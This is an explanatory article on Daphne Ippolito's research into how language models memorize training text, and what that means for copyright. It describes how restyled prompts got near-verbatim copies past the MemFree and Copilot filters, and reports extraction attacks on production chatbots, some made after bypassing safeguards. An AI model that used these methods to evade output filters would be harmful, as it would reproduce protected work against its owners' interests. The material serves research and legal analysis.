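# Daphne Ippolito on memorization, copyright and generative AI

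## Ippolito's research and the copyright questions it touches

Daphne Ippolito is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies build these models from enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web and much of it copyrighted. Ippolito has led or co-written much of the research showing that the models can reproduce passages of that text word for word or nearly so.

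In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI (software that produces text, images or other media on request) infringes copyright. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), Ippolito's frequent co-author, worried that lawyers were citing his extraction papers as proof both that models violate copyright and that they don't.

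### From story-writing to memorization

Ippolito came to the subject through work on fiction. Her early papers, listed on Google Research's *Daphne Ippolito* page, include a 2019 method for filling in a missing stretch of a story and a 2020 method for choosing a story's next sentence. Another 2020 paper tested how well people and software can spot machine-written text. Even excerpts several sentences long could fool expert raters more than 30% of the time.

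She was then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, advised by Chris Callison-Burch at the university and Douglas Eck at Google. By 2021 she had also started part-time as a research scientist at Google Brain, the company's deep learning unit, according to MIT's *Daphne Ippolito*. She finished her PhD in 2022 and planned to start at Carnegie Mellon in the fall of 2023.

She stayed at Google. Schmidt Sciences' *Daphne Ippolito*, an undated first-person profile, lists her as an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. At Google she worked on PaLM and Gemma, two of the company's language models. Some of the best-known evidence that language models copy therefore comes from someone who helps build them, though it isn't obvious whether this makes the evidence more or less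 credible.

Her work on writing tools shows why copying would matter to an ordinary user. Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, commissioned 13 published writers to produce stories of 1,000 to 1,500 words with Wordcraft, a text editor that drew its suggestions from Google's language model LaMDA. The writers had eight weeks and no instructions about how much of the text the model should write. They kept journals and were each interviewed twice. Many wanted a brainstorming partner or a research assistant, and complained that the suggestions were bland and had no distinctive voice. One writer, the poet Michelle Taransky, hoped the model would let her draw on the catalogues of favorite authors, which she could never read in full. A model that can do that has been trained on other people's books, and a writer who pastes its suggestions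 into a story cannot easily tell which sentences are new.

In the abstract of a 2024 talk for the Stanford NLP Group, Ippolito connected memorization to plagiarism. She wrote that users of creative writing assistants see novelty and avoiding plagiarism as crucial, yet an attacker can get popular models to output hundreds of thousands of tokens of memorized text, even when a filter is supposed to prevent it. Plagiarism is taking credit for someone else's work, while copyright infringement is taking protected expression without permission or a legal excuse, so a person can do either without the other.

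### How a passage becomes retrievable

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, software runs the model on real text, compares its predictions with the token that followed, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable next time. The software doesn't store the documents as files in the model. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

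Most of what training produces is general: grammar, common facts, the usual shape of a news story. Some passages, though, end up with very high probabilities attached to their exact wording. The arithmetic explains why this matters so much. The chance that a model reproduces a passage of *n* tokens after a given prompt is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the passage's *i*-th token once the prompt and all the earlier tokens are in place. Take a passage of 50 tokens, a couple of sentences. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the whole passage comes out about once in a quadrillion tries. At 0.9 per token it comes out about once in 190 tries, and at 0.99 about 60% of the time. A modest rise in the model's confidence about each word separates a passage that nobody will ever see again from one that appears on most attempts. (The figures are illustrative, and real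 probabilities vary from token to token.)

Repetition is the main factor raising the probabilities. Ippolito co-wrote a 2022 paper on deduplication, the removal of repeated passages before training. She and her colleagues found one example in C4, a widely used collection of web text, with more than 200,000 near-duplicates, and models trained on data with the duplicates left in were more likely to generate memorized text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* reports a compatible result from experiments that planted sequences in training data. The researchers found that a sequence had to recur a non-trivial number of times before a model memorized it verbatim, that better models memorized more, and that shuffling a sequence's tokens made it harder for well-trained models to memorize.

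Carlini also describes experiments in which larger models reproduced more of their training data than smaller ones. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the experimenters ran the same test on models that had trained on other data, and those models did not improve with size. Carlini cautions that when a model appears to memorize a passage it saw only once, "once" means once in that exact form, and an almost identical version might occur a million times elsewhere in the data.

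### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) complained in *The Files Are in the Computer* that parties, courts and scholars in these disputes meant different things by "memorization", and set out to define the terms.

Suppose admirers have pasted a forty-line poem onto hundreds of websites, and a model is trained on those sites. The model has *memorized* the poem if someone can extract an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Memorization is a property of the model, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone ever tries to extract the poem.

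A researcher types the first two lines of a forty-line poem into a model to see whether it will supply the rest, and it does. This is *extraction*, which means deliberately prompting a model to output memorized training data. A teenager asks for a few verses about winter to put in a card and gets the same poem. This is *regurgitation*, which covers any output of memorized training data, whether or not the user was looking for it. The researcher's result is therefore both, while the teenager's is only regurgitation.

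Extracting a text from a model proves that the model memorized it, but failing to extract it is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the researcher may have used the wrong prompt. Carlini reports that prompting with 500 words of context recovers far more than prompting with 50. An extraction also doesn't show how often an accident like the teenager's happens. Carlini says he uses adversarial prompts to look for the worst case, and that his totals are lower bounds on memorization, not estimates of what ordinary users see.

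The words "near-exact" and "substantial" also leave room for argument. How near is near? Ippolito's paper on verbatim filters is largely about that question.

### What copyright law asks

Copyright protects original expression, such as the particular words of a novel, but not ideas, facts or general style. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to make and distribute copies, with exceptions. To win an infringement case in the United States, the owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the copying took enough of its protected expression to be unlawful.

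Courts use the term "substantial similarity" for the second part of that showing. The exact test varies between courts and has no fixed word count, but broadly a judge or jury compares the two works and asks whether they are similar in what copyright protects. A close retelling may therefore infringe even if few sentences are identical, and a long match of legal boilerplate may not count as substantial similarity at all.

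Even then the defendant can plead fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying. A court weighs four factors, without a set formula: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

With generative AI, an owner can object to three different acts of copying, and evidence of memorization does a different job in each.

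**Copying works to train a model.** A developer has to download and process works before training can start, and those copies exist whether or not the finished model memorizes any of the text. The main American dispute over these copies is whether making them is fair use, and it remains unresolved. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) reported in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that the judge in the consolidated New York suits against OpenAI and Microsoft was still considering the question in late October 2026. Memorization is secondary evidence in this dispute. An extracted passage can help show that a work was in the training data, which is useful when the developer keeps that data secret, and a plaintiff can argue that a model that reproduces passages from a book damages the market for it.

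**The model as a copy.** American law defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in a form from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine's help. Lemley and Cooper find the statute and the case law largely unhelpful in deciding whether model weights qualify if they yield a passage 60% of the time, or once in 190 tries. They expect courts to see a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward, though they call that result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) If the weights are a copy, every download of the model may be another one. Memorization evidence matters most on this question, since without memorization there is hardly a case to bring. Ippolito co-wrote neither Lemley and Cooper's article nor Cooper and Grimmelmann's, and their legal conclusions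 aren't hers.

**Copies in the outputs.** The usual test of substantial similarity applies here, which means comparing the output with the original. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) places Ippolito's research among studies that check outputs for similarity to training data. An extraction shows that a model can produce an infringing passage, but not that any customer has received one. If the only person who extracted the passage was a researcher looking for it, a defendant will ask who made the copy.

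Computer scientists also measure a different kind of similarity from the one courts judge. A program counts matching tokens whether or not they are expressive. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) treats this as a general confusion, and notes that some courts have relied heavily on computer science findings while the relation between memorization and legal copying remains unclear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) point out in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that most technical studies sample the training data at random and report an average rate, but a copyright owner sues over a particular work. The average can be close to zero even when a model reproduces one book in full.

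### Where to find her views

Ippolito's papers deserve the most weight because they describe experiments that other people can check. But a remark about copyright in a paper's introduction usually explains why the researchers ran the experiment, not what they found. Ippolito is listed first on the Wordcraft study and the paper about verbatim filters, which in computer science normally means she led the work. On other papers she is one of many authors, and the PaLM paper has dozens. Carlini objected when a court filing credited him personally with a sentence from a nine-author paper on image models. Ippolito also co-wrote that paper, and it would be just as wrong to attribute the sentence to her personally.

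She has also written for lawyers. *AI and Law* (Lee, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) is an explainer by four named authors, including Ippolito. She wrote its chapter on training data with two co-authors. Cooper and Katherine Lee alone wrote the introduction, which sets out the copyright debates. The chapter is good evidence of how Ippolito thinks engineers should describe their data to lawyers, though she is only one of its three authors.

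Her talks are closer to her own voice but give less detail. The Stanford abstract is one paragraph long and reports joint work. The abstract for a February 2025 lecture in NYU's *NLP and Text-as-Data Speaker Series* (2025) covers how small decisions in preparing data affect a model's performance, and the trouble with relying on a public internet that anyone can edit. These abstracts indicate what she considers important, but reading a legal position into them would be a stretch.

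Reporters have asked Ippolito about how to recognize machine-written text (she told one that the word "the" turns up too often) and about the difficulty of finding good training data as AI output spreads across the web. She appears to have given no interview or testimony on copyright, so her views on it have to be inferred mainly from her technical and explanatory writing.

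## Why she argues that verbatim matching is too narrow a test

A company can try to stop its model from regurgitating training data by comparing each output with that data and blocking whatever matches. In June 2022 the code-hosting company GitHub added a filter like this to Copilot, its AI tool for writing software. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter of the same kind. It stopped almost all exact copying but let near-verbatim copies through.

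The paper has eight authors and a note on their contributions. Ippolito proposed the filter, helped program it and ran the tests on GPT-3 and PaLM. Carlini identified its weaknesses, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich had the idea of getting around such filters by restyling the prompt. The argument is therefore a joint one, and it criticizes an idea that came from Ippolito, the first author. In a 2023 conference poster on the same work, Ippolito and colleagues explain that they wrote about a bad method because real products use methods like it.

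Although the title refers to privacy, both the paper and the poster also mention copyright near the start as a reason to care about memorization, but neither makes a legal argument.

### How MemFree works

Ippolito's filter, MemFree decoding, checks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens ("decoding" is the stage at which a model picks its tokens). The researchers set n at 10. Much shorter runs are often stock phrases, while a much larger n would let short but distinctive passages through.

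The researchers first built the list by collecting every 10-gram that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, since models mostly memorize text that repeats. They stored these 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact lookup table.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program runs it through several formulas (seven in this case). Each formula gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up an item, the program runs the same formulas and checks the same positions. If any of the bits is 0, the item is not in the table. If they are all 1, it probably is, although other items may have set those bits between them. A Bloom filter can therefore raise false alarms, but it never misses anything stored in it. For N items and a false-alarm rate of f, the row needs this many bits:

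−N × ln(f) / (ln 2)²

At the 1% rate the researchers accepted, each 10-gram took about 9.6 bits, and their whole list took up 1.6 gigabytes. Storing every 10-gram in the Pile, repeated or not, would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

The software then checks each token before it joins the text:

1. The model proposes its most likely next token.
2. The software adds this token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram.
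3. If there is a match, the software sets the token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely token in the same way.
4. If there is no match, the token stays and the model moves on.

Suppose a model is reciting the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and count each word as one token. It has written "It was the best of times, it was the", and its next candidate is "worst". The software rejects "worst" because it completes a famous ten-word run. The next candidate might be "Worst" with a capital W, which is a different token, and the 10-gram it completes isn't on the list. The model writes "Worst" and continues with Dickens's text. For the next nine words, every 10-gram contains the stray capital, so the software doesn't block another word until the twentieth.

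If this goes on for 50 tokens, the software changes tokens 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Every run of ten now includes a change, so the passage contains no listed 10-gram, yet 45 of its 50 tokens are still the original author's. (This assumes that the model finds its way back to the original after each change. Often it doesn't, which is why MemFree does some good.)

### What got past it

MemFree needs access to the training data, so the researchers tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They used four model sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion weights, and 30,000 passages from the Pile, grouped by how often each occurred. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and had it generate the next 50, always choosing the most likely token.

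Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly. With the filter it reproduced four, all from passages too rare to be on the list. (The sample deliberately included a lot of repeated text, so 12,000 in 30,000 isn't the rate for the Pile as a whole.)

By a verbatim test, the filtered outputs contained almost no memorized text, but they still scored around 0.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, regardless of the model's size. Any reader would recognize some of them as copies. In a news item about condors, the software blocked "Wildlife" after "California Department of Fish and". It then blocked "Game", which used to be part of the department's name, and the model wrote the misspelling "Wildife" instead.

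Ippolito and colleagues call this "cheating", though the model has no intent. When the software removes the most likely token, the next most likely one is often the same word with a typo or different capitalization, or a synonym. The more firmly a model has memorized a passage, the more easily it returns to the original wording afterwards.

Many of the closest matches were lists of numbers, which matter little for copyright. The filter also blocked plenty of text that nobody owns. In a standard collection of summaries of US bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contained at least one 10-gram that the filter would reject. Some of these matches were false alarms, and others were the long official names of statutes.

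Changing the n-gram length doesn't fix this. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) describes tests of MemFree with n set to 6, 12 and 24. Larger values harmed the model's usefulness less but also blocked less copying, and near-duplicates got through at every setting.

### GPT-3, PaLM and Copilot

Ippolito's experiments used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of PaLM. The training data was secret, so the researchers chose texts that the models had probably memorized: open-source licenses, famous speeches, monologues, the openings of novels and song lyrics. They gave each model the first 100 words and compared the 50 words it wrote next with the next 50 in the original text. Then they repeated the test with the spaces in the prompt doubled, or with the prompt entirely in lowercase or capitals.

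The newer GPT-3 closely reproduced 30 of 42 licenses from the plain prompt, 25 with doubled spaces, 25 in lowercase and 13 in capitals. For 77 openings of novels, the figures were seven, four, five and zero. Restyling the prompt made copying less common, sometimes drastically. The older GPT-3 went from reproducing 20 of 100 speeches to reproducing one when the spaces were doubled. But the copies that did appear followed the style of the prompt, so a filter looking for exact matches could easily have missed them. The models were not running such a filter, and the experiment measured the copying that one would be likely to miss.

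The researchers switched on Copilot's filter and prompted Copilot for a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped before finishing the function. When they changed surface features of the prompt, such as its formatting or variable names, Copilot produced the whole function in the new style.

Some copies got past the filter without any such trick. Copilot sometimes responded to ordinary prompts from heavily duplicated text with near-copies that had changed capitals, small errors or different whitespace. The whitespace cases surprised the researchers because GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored whitespace. These case studies show that the filter could fail, but not how often. The researchers sent the paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

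### Scoring a near copy

If exact matching misses copies, researchers need another way to count them. Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, which comes from machine translation, where it scores a program's translation against a human one. It combines four fractions:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the original, p₂ is the same share for two-token runs, and so on up to p₄. B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the original, and equals 1 when the lengths match.

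If the 50-token passage is changed at tokens 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the new tokens occur nowhere else in the original, the fractions of matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams are 45/50, 40/49, 35/48 and 30/47. BLEU is then about 0.76, just above the 0.75 that the researchers required an output to exceed to count as memorized. If the five changes fall at tokens 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 instead, the output still keeps 45 of the original 50 tokens and still contains no intact 10-gram, but BLEU falls to about 0.73 and the output no longer counts as memorized.

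The researchers applied this threshold to an earlier extraction experiment, with no filter running. In the most extreme case, they found twice as many memorized passages as exact matching had, though that figure depends on the threshold they chose.

Ippolito and her co-authors chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it could overcount or undercount, since a human judge might not see every flagged output as a copy. They are more confident in the appendix, where they report that every example they examined above 0.75 was an unambiguous copy, as were some below it, and call the result a reliable lower bound. The warning in the main text seems safer to rely on, because small changes can move a passage across the threshold.

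### What she and her co-authors conclude

Their main conclusion is that an output isn't necessarily new just because it passes a verbatim check. A developer who finds no exact match has ruled out only verbatim copying, and the model may still have slightly altered a memorized passage.

Ippolito and her coauthors would keep verbatim tests, which they consider an efficient way to find "obvious and undeniable memorization". A ten-word match may be a coincidence, but a match of several hundred words is very unlikely to be one. But they call defenses against verbatim copying "necessary but not sufficient".

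Ippolito and her co-authors suggest replacing the exact definition with one that borrows from plagiarism detection, which already deals with reordered and paraphrased text, and from research on image models, where a recognizable likeness can count even if the pixels differ. But they give no general definition and doubt that a single one would work, because English prose and computer code have different standards for what counts as the same passage, and other languages would need their own. It is also impossible to list every restyling in advance. The poster describes a "cat-and-mouse game" between people who build filters and people who get around them.

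A looser definition also makes it harder to separate memorization from ordinary knowledge, because a model's correct statement of a common fact will resemble many sentences in its training data. The paper makes a strong case against relying on exact matches but leaves open how much resemblance should count as memorization.

### Why a BLEU score isn't a legal finding

Ippolito doesn't propose using the 0.75 BLEU threshold to measure substantial similarity in court. She and her co-authors don't compare BLEU with the legal test, so the objections here are inferences from how BLEU and the legal test work.

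BLEU gives protected and unprotected words the same weight. The researchers' borderline examples include part of a pop song, which scored 0.79, and part of a standard legal document for waiving copyright, which scored 0.76. The scores are nearly the same, but a songwriter might well sue over the song, and it's hard to imagine anyone suing over the legal document.

Verbatim matching can also miss possible infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* explains that factual works get "thin" protection, which covers only literal or near-identical copying. Novels get "thick" protection, which can extend to distinctive characters and the structure of the story, so a novelist could still have a case over a retelling that scores close to zero on verbatim matching.

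A better formula is unlikely to solve this. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) sets out a mathematical framework for copyright and generative models, but it assumes a function that decides substantial similarity and suggests that a precise definition may be impossible. BLEU is more useful for finding passages that a person should then compare.

### Newer ways to measure near copies

Researchers have since moved beyond checking a single output against a BLEU threshold. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues credit Ippolito's paper with showing that exact matching misses memorized text. They count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an output into the original, and accept up to five in a 50-token passage. Both versions of the example above would count as matches,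 wherever the changes fall.

They also add up the probabilities of the exact text and its near copies. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from Meta's Llama 1 model differs slightly from the book, so it fails a test that checks only that output for an exact match. Yet the model has a 14% chance of producing Fitzgerald's exact words, and at least a 72% chance of producing either those words or a near copy.

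Calculating such a figure exactly is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change just two tokens in a passage of 50. Random sampling can take around 100,000 tries per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead build up the continuation one token at a time, keeping only the 20 most probable partial versions at each step. They then add the probabilities of all the finished versions that are close enough to the original. The method can miss some near copies, so the total is a lower bound, but it takes only about as much computation as 20 samples.

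They tried this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least one in a thousand. For the largest version, 1.42% of the passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable when near copies were included. This increase of about 80% is within the twofold range that Ippolito and her colleagues had reported with a cruder method. The gap can be much wider for a single book. With the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 overlapping passages of *Gatsby* were extractable only as near copies, and for 1,289 of those the measured probability of the exact wording was zero. A typical difference was a space after a dash.

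*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) treats exact matching as too strict for outputs of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. Its method instead identifies long near-verbatim blocks and ignores short resemblances that might be coincidental.

The main objection to any looser test is that matches can occur by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) checked how often a model reproduces text it can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages. The false-positive rate, based on the newer passages, was 1.84%, so predictable prose could account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. When the match had to be 50 tokens long, the two rates were 0.74%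 and 0.04%.

A ten-token match is therefore weak evidence of memorization, even though ten tokens may be a sensible length for a cautious filter. Ippolito and her co-authors reported no comparison with unseen text for their BLEU threshold, but their passages were 50 tokens long, and a close match of that length is much less likely to be a coincidence.

### Copilot's filter now

GitHub has changed the filter since the 2022 tests. The original option blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). In 2023 the company began testing an alternative called code referencing, which shows the user where the matching code appears and under what license (GitHub, 2023).

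Customers can still choose to block matches. According to Salva, in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, the software compares lexemes, the small units of code such as names and operators, and hides any suggestion with 65 or more that match public code on GitHub, which is still roughly 150 characters. Comparing lexemes ought to make whitespace irrelevant, but a renamed variable is a different lexeme, and Salva mentions no allowance for that. If the 65 have to be consecutive, one change in every 65 lexemes would be enough to avoid the block, compared with one in every ten in the Dickens example.

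The filter compares suggestions only with public code on GitHub, and GitHub refreshes its index every few months, so it can miss very recent code and anything hosted elsewhere. GitHub says that under 1% of suggestions match, but by Ippolito's argument that figure includes only the copying the filter can recognize.

Salva explains that GitHub will defend business customers against copyright claims over unmodified suggestions if they have set the filter to block verbatim matches. However, passing the filter doesn't show that the code is original.

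In February 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* that the version of Copilot that works on its own in the background doesn't support blocking. Even if a customer has chosen to block matches, the agent can still use the matching code, and the software records the match in the session log with a link to the original.

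## What extraction experiments show about a copyrighted work

Between 2021 and 2024, Ippolito co-wrote five papers that measure how much training data generative models reproduce. The researchers chose their samples and prompts to learn how common memorization is and what makes it worse. They did not set out in any of the papers to examine a particular copyrighted book or picture, which is what a copyright owner cares about.

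### How often models copy

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained three versions of a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained one on the original C4 web collection, in which a 61-word sentence of advice on wedding design occurred 61,036 times. They trained the other two on copies of C4 from which they had removed repeated text, using a different method for each. Each model then generated 100,000 samples with no prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

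After two passes through the training data, copied tokens made up 1.57% of the first model's output, compared with 0.26% and 0.17% for the models trained on deduplicated data. These percentages include stock phrases and phone numbers as well as lines of poetry. Lee and colleagues thought much of the copied text was fairly innocuous, so the rate for text that an author might sue over was presumably lower.

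In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (February 2022) studied what a model produces when given the start of a training passage. They used GPT-Neo and the Pile, as Ippolito later did for MemFree, and counted a passage as extractable if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. The extraction rate was higher for passages repeated in the training data, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the rate. The largest model completed 33% of the passages with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450.

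Those percentages come from a sample that the researchers filled with repeated text because a random sample would have contained hardly any. When they sampled at random, the largest model completed 7% of passages, given the preceding 950 tokens. A GPT-2 model that had not been trained on the Pile completed 2%, presumably because some text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable.

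The rates differ widely between families of models. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights reproduced 53.6% of passages that occurred 100 times. A model of similar size from the T5 family, which learns by filling in blanks, reproduced 3.5%. The largest OPT model in the test, with 66 billion weights, memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. It had learned from data that overlapped with the Pile but had been deduplicated. The link between repetition and memorization is still useful, but these models are years out of date, so their percentages are not a reliable guide to current chatbots.

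### Average rates and single books

A model can memorize an entire book and still have a low average rate of memorization. In a collection of 1,000 books of equal length, one model might memorize six in full and nothing of the rest, while another memorizes 0.6% of each. A test on random passages would give both models a rate of 0.6%, but the writers of the six books would have a much stronger complaint than anyone else.

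In 2025, other researchers found something close to the first case. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated as a torrent and that several developers trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

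The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each stop they used the first 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They then worked out how much of the book was extractable:

coverage = characters inside at least one extractable passage ÷ characters in the book

The result depends on the minimum probability at which a passage counts. The table gives coverage at 1%, where a passage would appear about once in 100 tries, and at 50%. All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both books.

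| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | *Harry Potter*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, although the book was in the same training data as *Harry Potter*.

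The test supplies real text from the book at every step, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that someone could extract the whole novel. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few words from the first line, and it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire book. They call this an extreme case. Even for this model, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. The researchers hand-picked half the sample, including popular titles and works by authors suing Meta, so the share of memorized books in it isn't an estimate of the share among books in general.

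### How the image study chose its pictures

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a caption. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether the result could be a training image. A copy is almost never identical in every pixel, so they measured the distance between two images:

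distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding pixel values in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. Identical images have a distance of 0. The researchers counted any distance up to 0.15 as an extraction. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG produces a copy at a distance of about 0.02 from the original.

Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million images. The researchers picked the 350,000 most duplicated ones and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 images were nearly the same, since a model that isn't copying should produce a different picture each time. They extracted 94 images by the distance test, and put the total at 109 after inspecting the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye.

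That is about one image for every 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to work. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such attacks have depended on outside help, such as known captions and access to the training set. The figure of 109 is of little use to an artist whose picture appeared online once. When the researchers who recovered those 109 images tried the 10,000 most unusual images, they recovered none from Stable Diffusion. But Google's Imagen reproduced three of 500 unusual images, each of which occurred only once in its training data, and 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated.

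About 35% of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion carried an explicit copyright notice that didn't permit free reuse. Another 61% had no notice of their own, but the copyright terms of the website they came from may have covered them.

The distance test is strict enough to exclude a recognizable picture of Barack Obama that Stable Diffusion produced, because the picture was not close to any training photograph. The researchers say in a footnote that engineers and lawyers were still debating whether this sort of memorization means that a model "contains" its training data, and they don't take a side.

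Later that year, Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from newer systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Webster still obtained largely intact copies from systems whose developers had deduplicated the training data.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages from the model behind ChatGPT for $200. The passages included paragraphs from novels and complete poems, and the longest, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters. An earlier test with a different kind of prompt had made the model look unusually safe. When researchers fed it random snippets of text, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long passages copied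 from the web, a lower rate than they found for much smaller models.

The researchers now had a set of passages that they knew the model had memorized, so they could check how well an ordinary test would have done. They took the 1,000 longest, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens and asked it to continue. It produced the exact ending 3.5% of the time, and came within five tokens of it in another 4% of cases. A sibling model with less training as a chatbot completed 75% of the same passages exactly. A plaintiff who ran only the first test would have missed more than nine in ten of the passages. (The successful prompt was specific to that model. The researchers discovered it in July 2023, told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing.)

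An extraction can also succeed without the researcher noticing. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its training data, so Nasr and colleagues compared its model's outputs with a stand-in, nine terabytes of public web text. They also searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found memorized text in 150. The automatic comparison found only 70 of those 150.

How much of a book can be extracted depends heavily on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues got about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The low figures for *Sandman Slim* come from 50-token prompts, so they could be too low as well.

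*Extracting books from production language models*, a January 2026 study of commercial systems, reports recovering 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. After bypassing safeguards, the researchers recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models. GPT-4.1 also eventually refused to continue, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than what the model had memorized.

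A negative result is stronger evidence when researchers have the weights and can calculate probabilities directly, which someone with access only to a chatbot can't do. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on a novel published after its training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came close to their threshold, even with 800-token prompts. If a book that was in the training data scores just as low with prompts that long, that is decent evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

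### What ordinary users receive

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to extract training data, as AI developers had pointed out in response to claims of copying. The developers also described regurgitation as rare. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, wrote or collected 3,696 innocent prompts for 15 writing tasks, including short stories, tutorials and recommendation letters. They gave these to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and measured each output's overlap rate, the share of its characters that fell within passages of at least 50 characters found verbatim in ten terabytes of web text.

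The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers found similar rates in two collections of real conversations with older models. But 50 characters is only about nine words, so the rate includes phrases anybody might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", as well as phrases that appeared on only a handful of web pages, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German".

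Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Six of the nine longest matches contained code. Encyclopedia entries had an average overlap above 27%, while half the stories written from Reddit prompts had no 50-character match. The risk to a novelist from someone asking for a story is therefore lower than the headline figure suggests.

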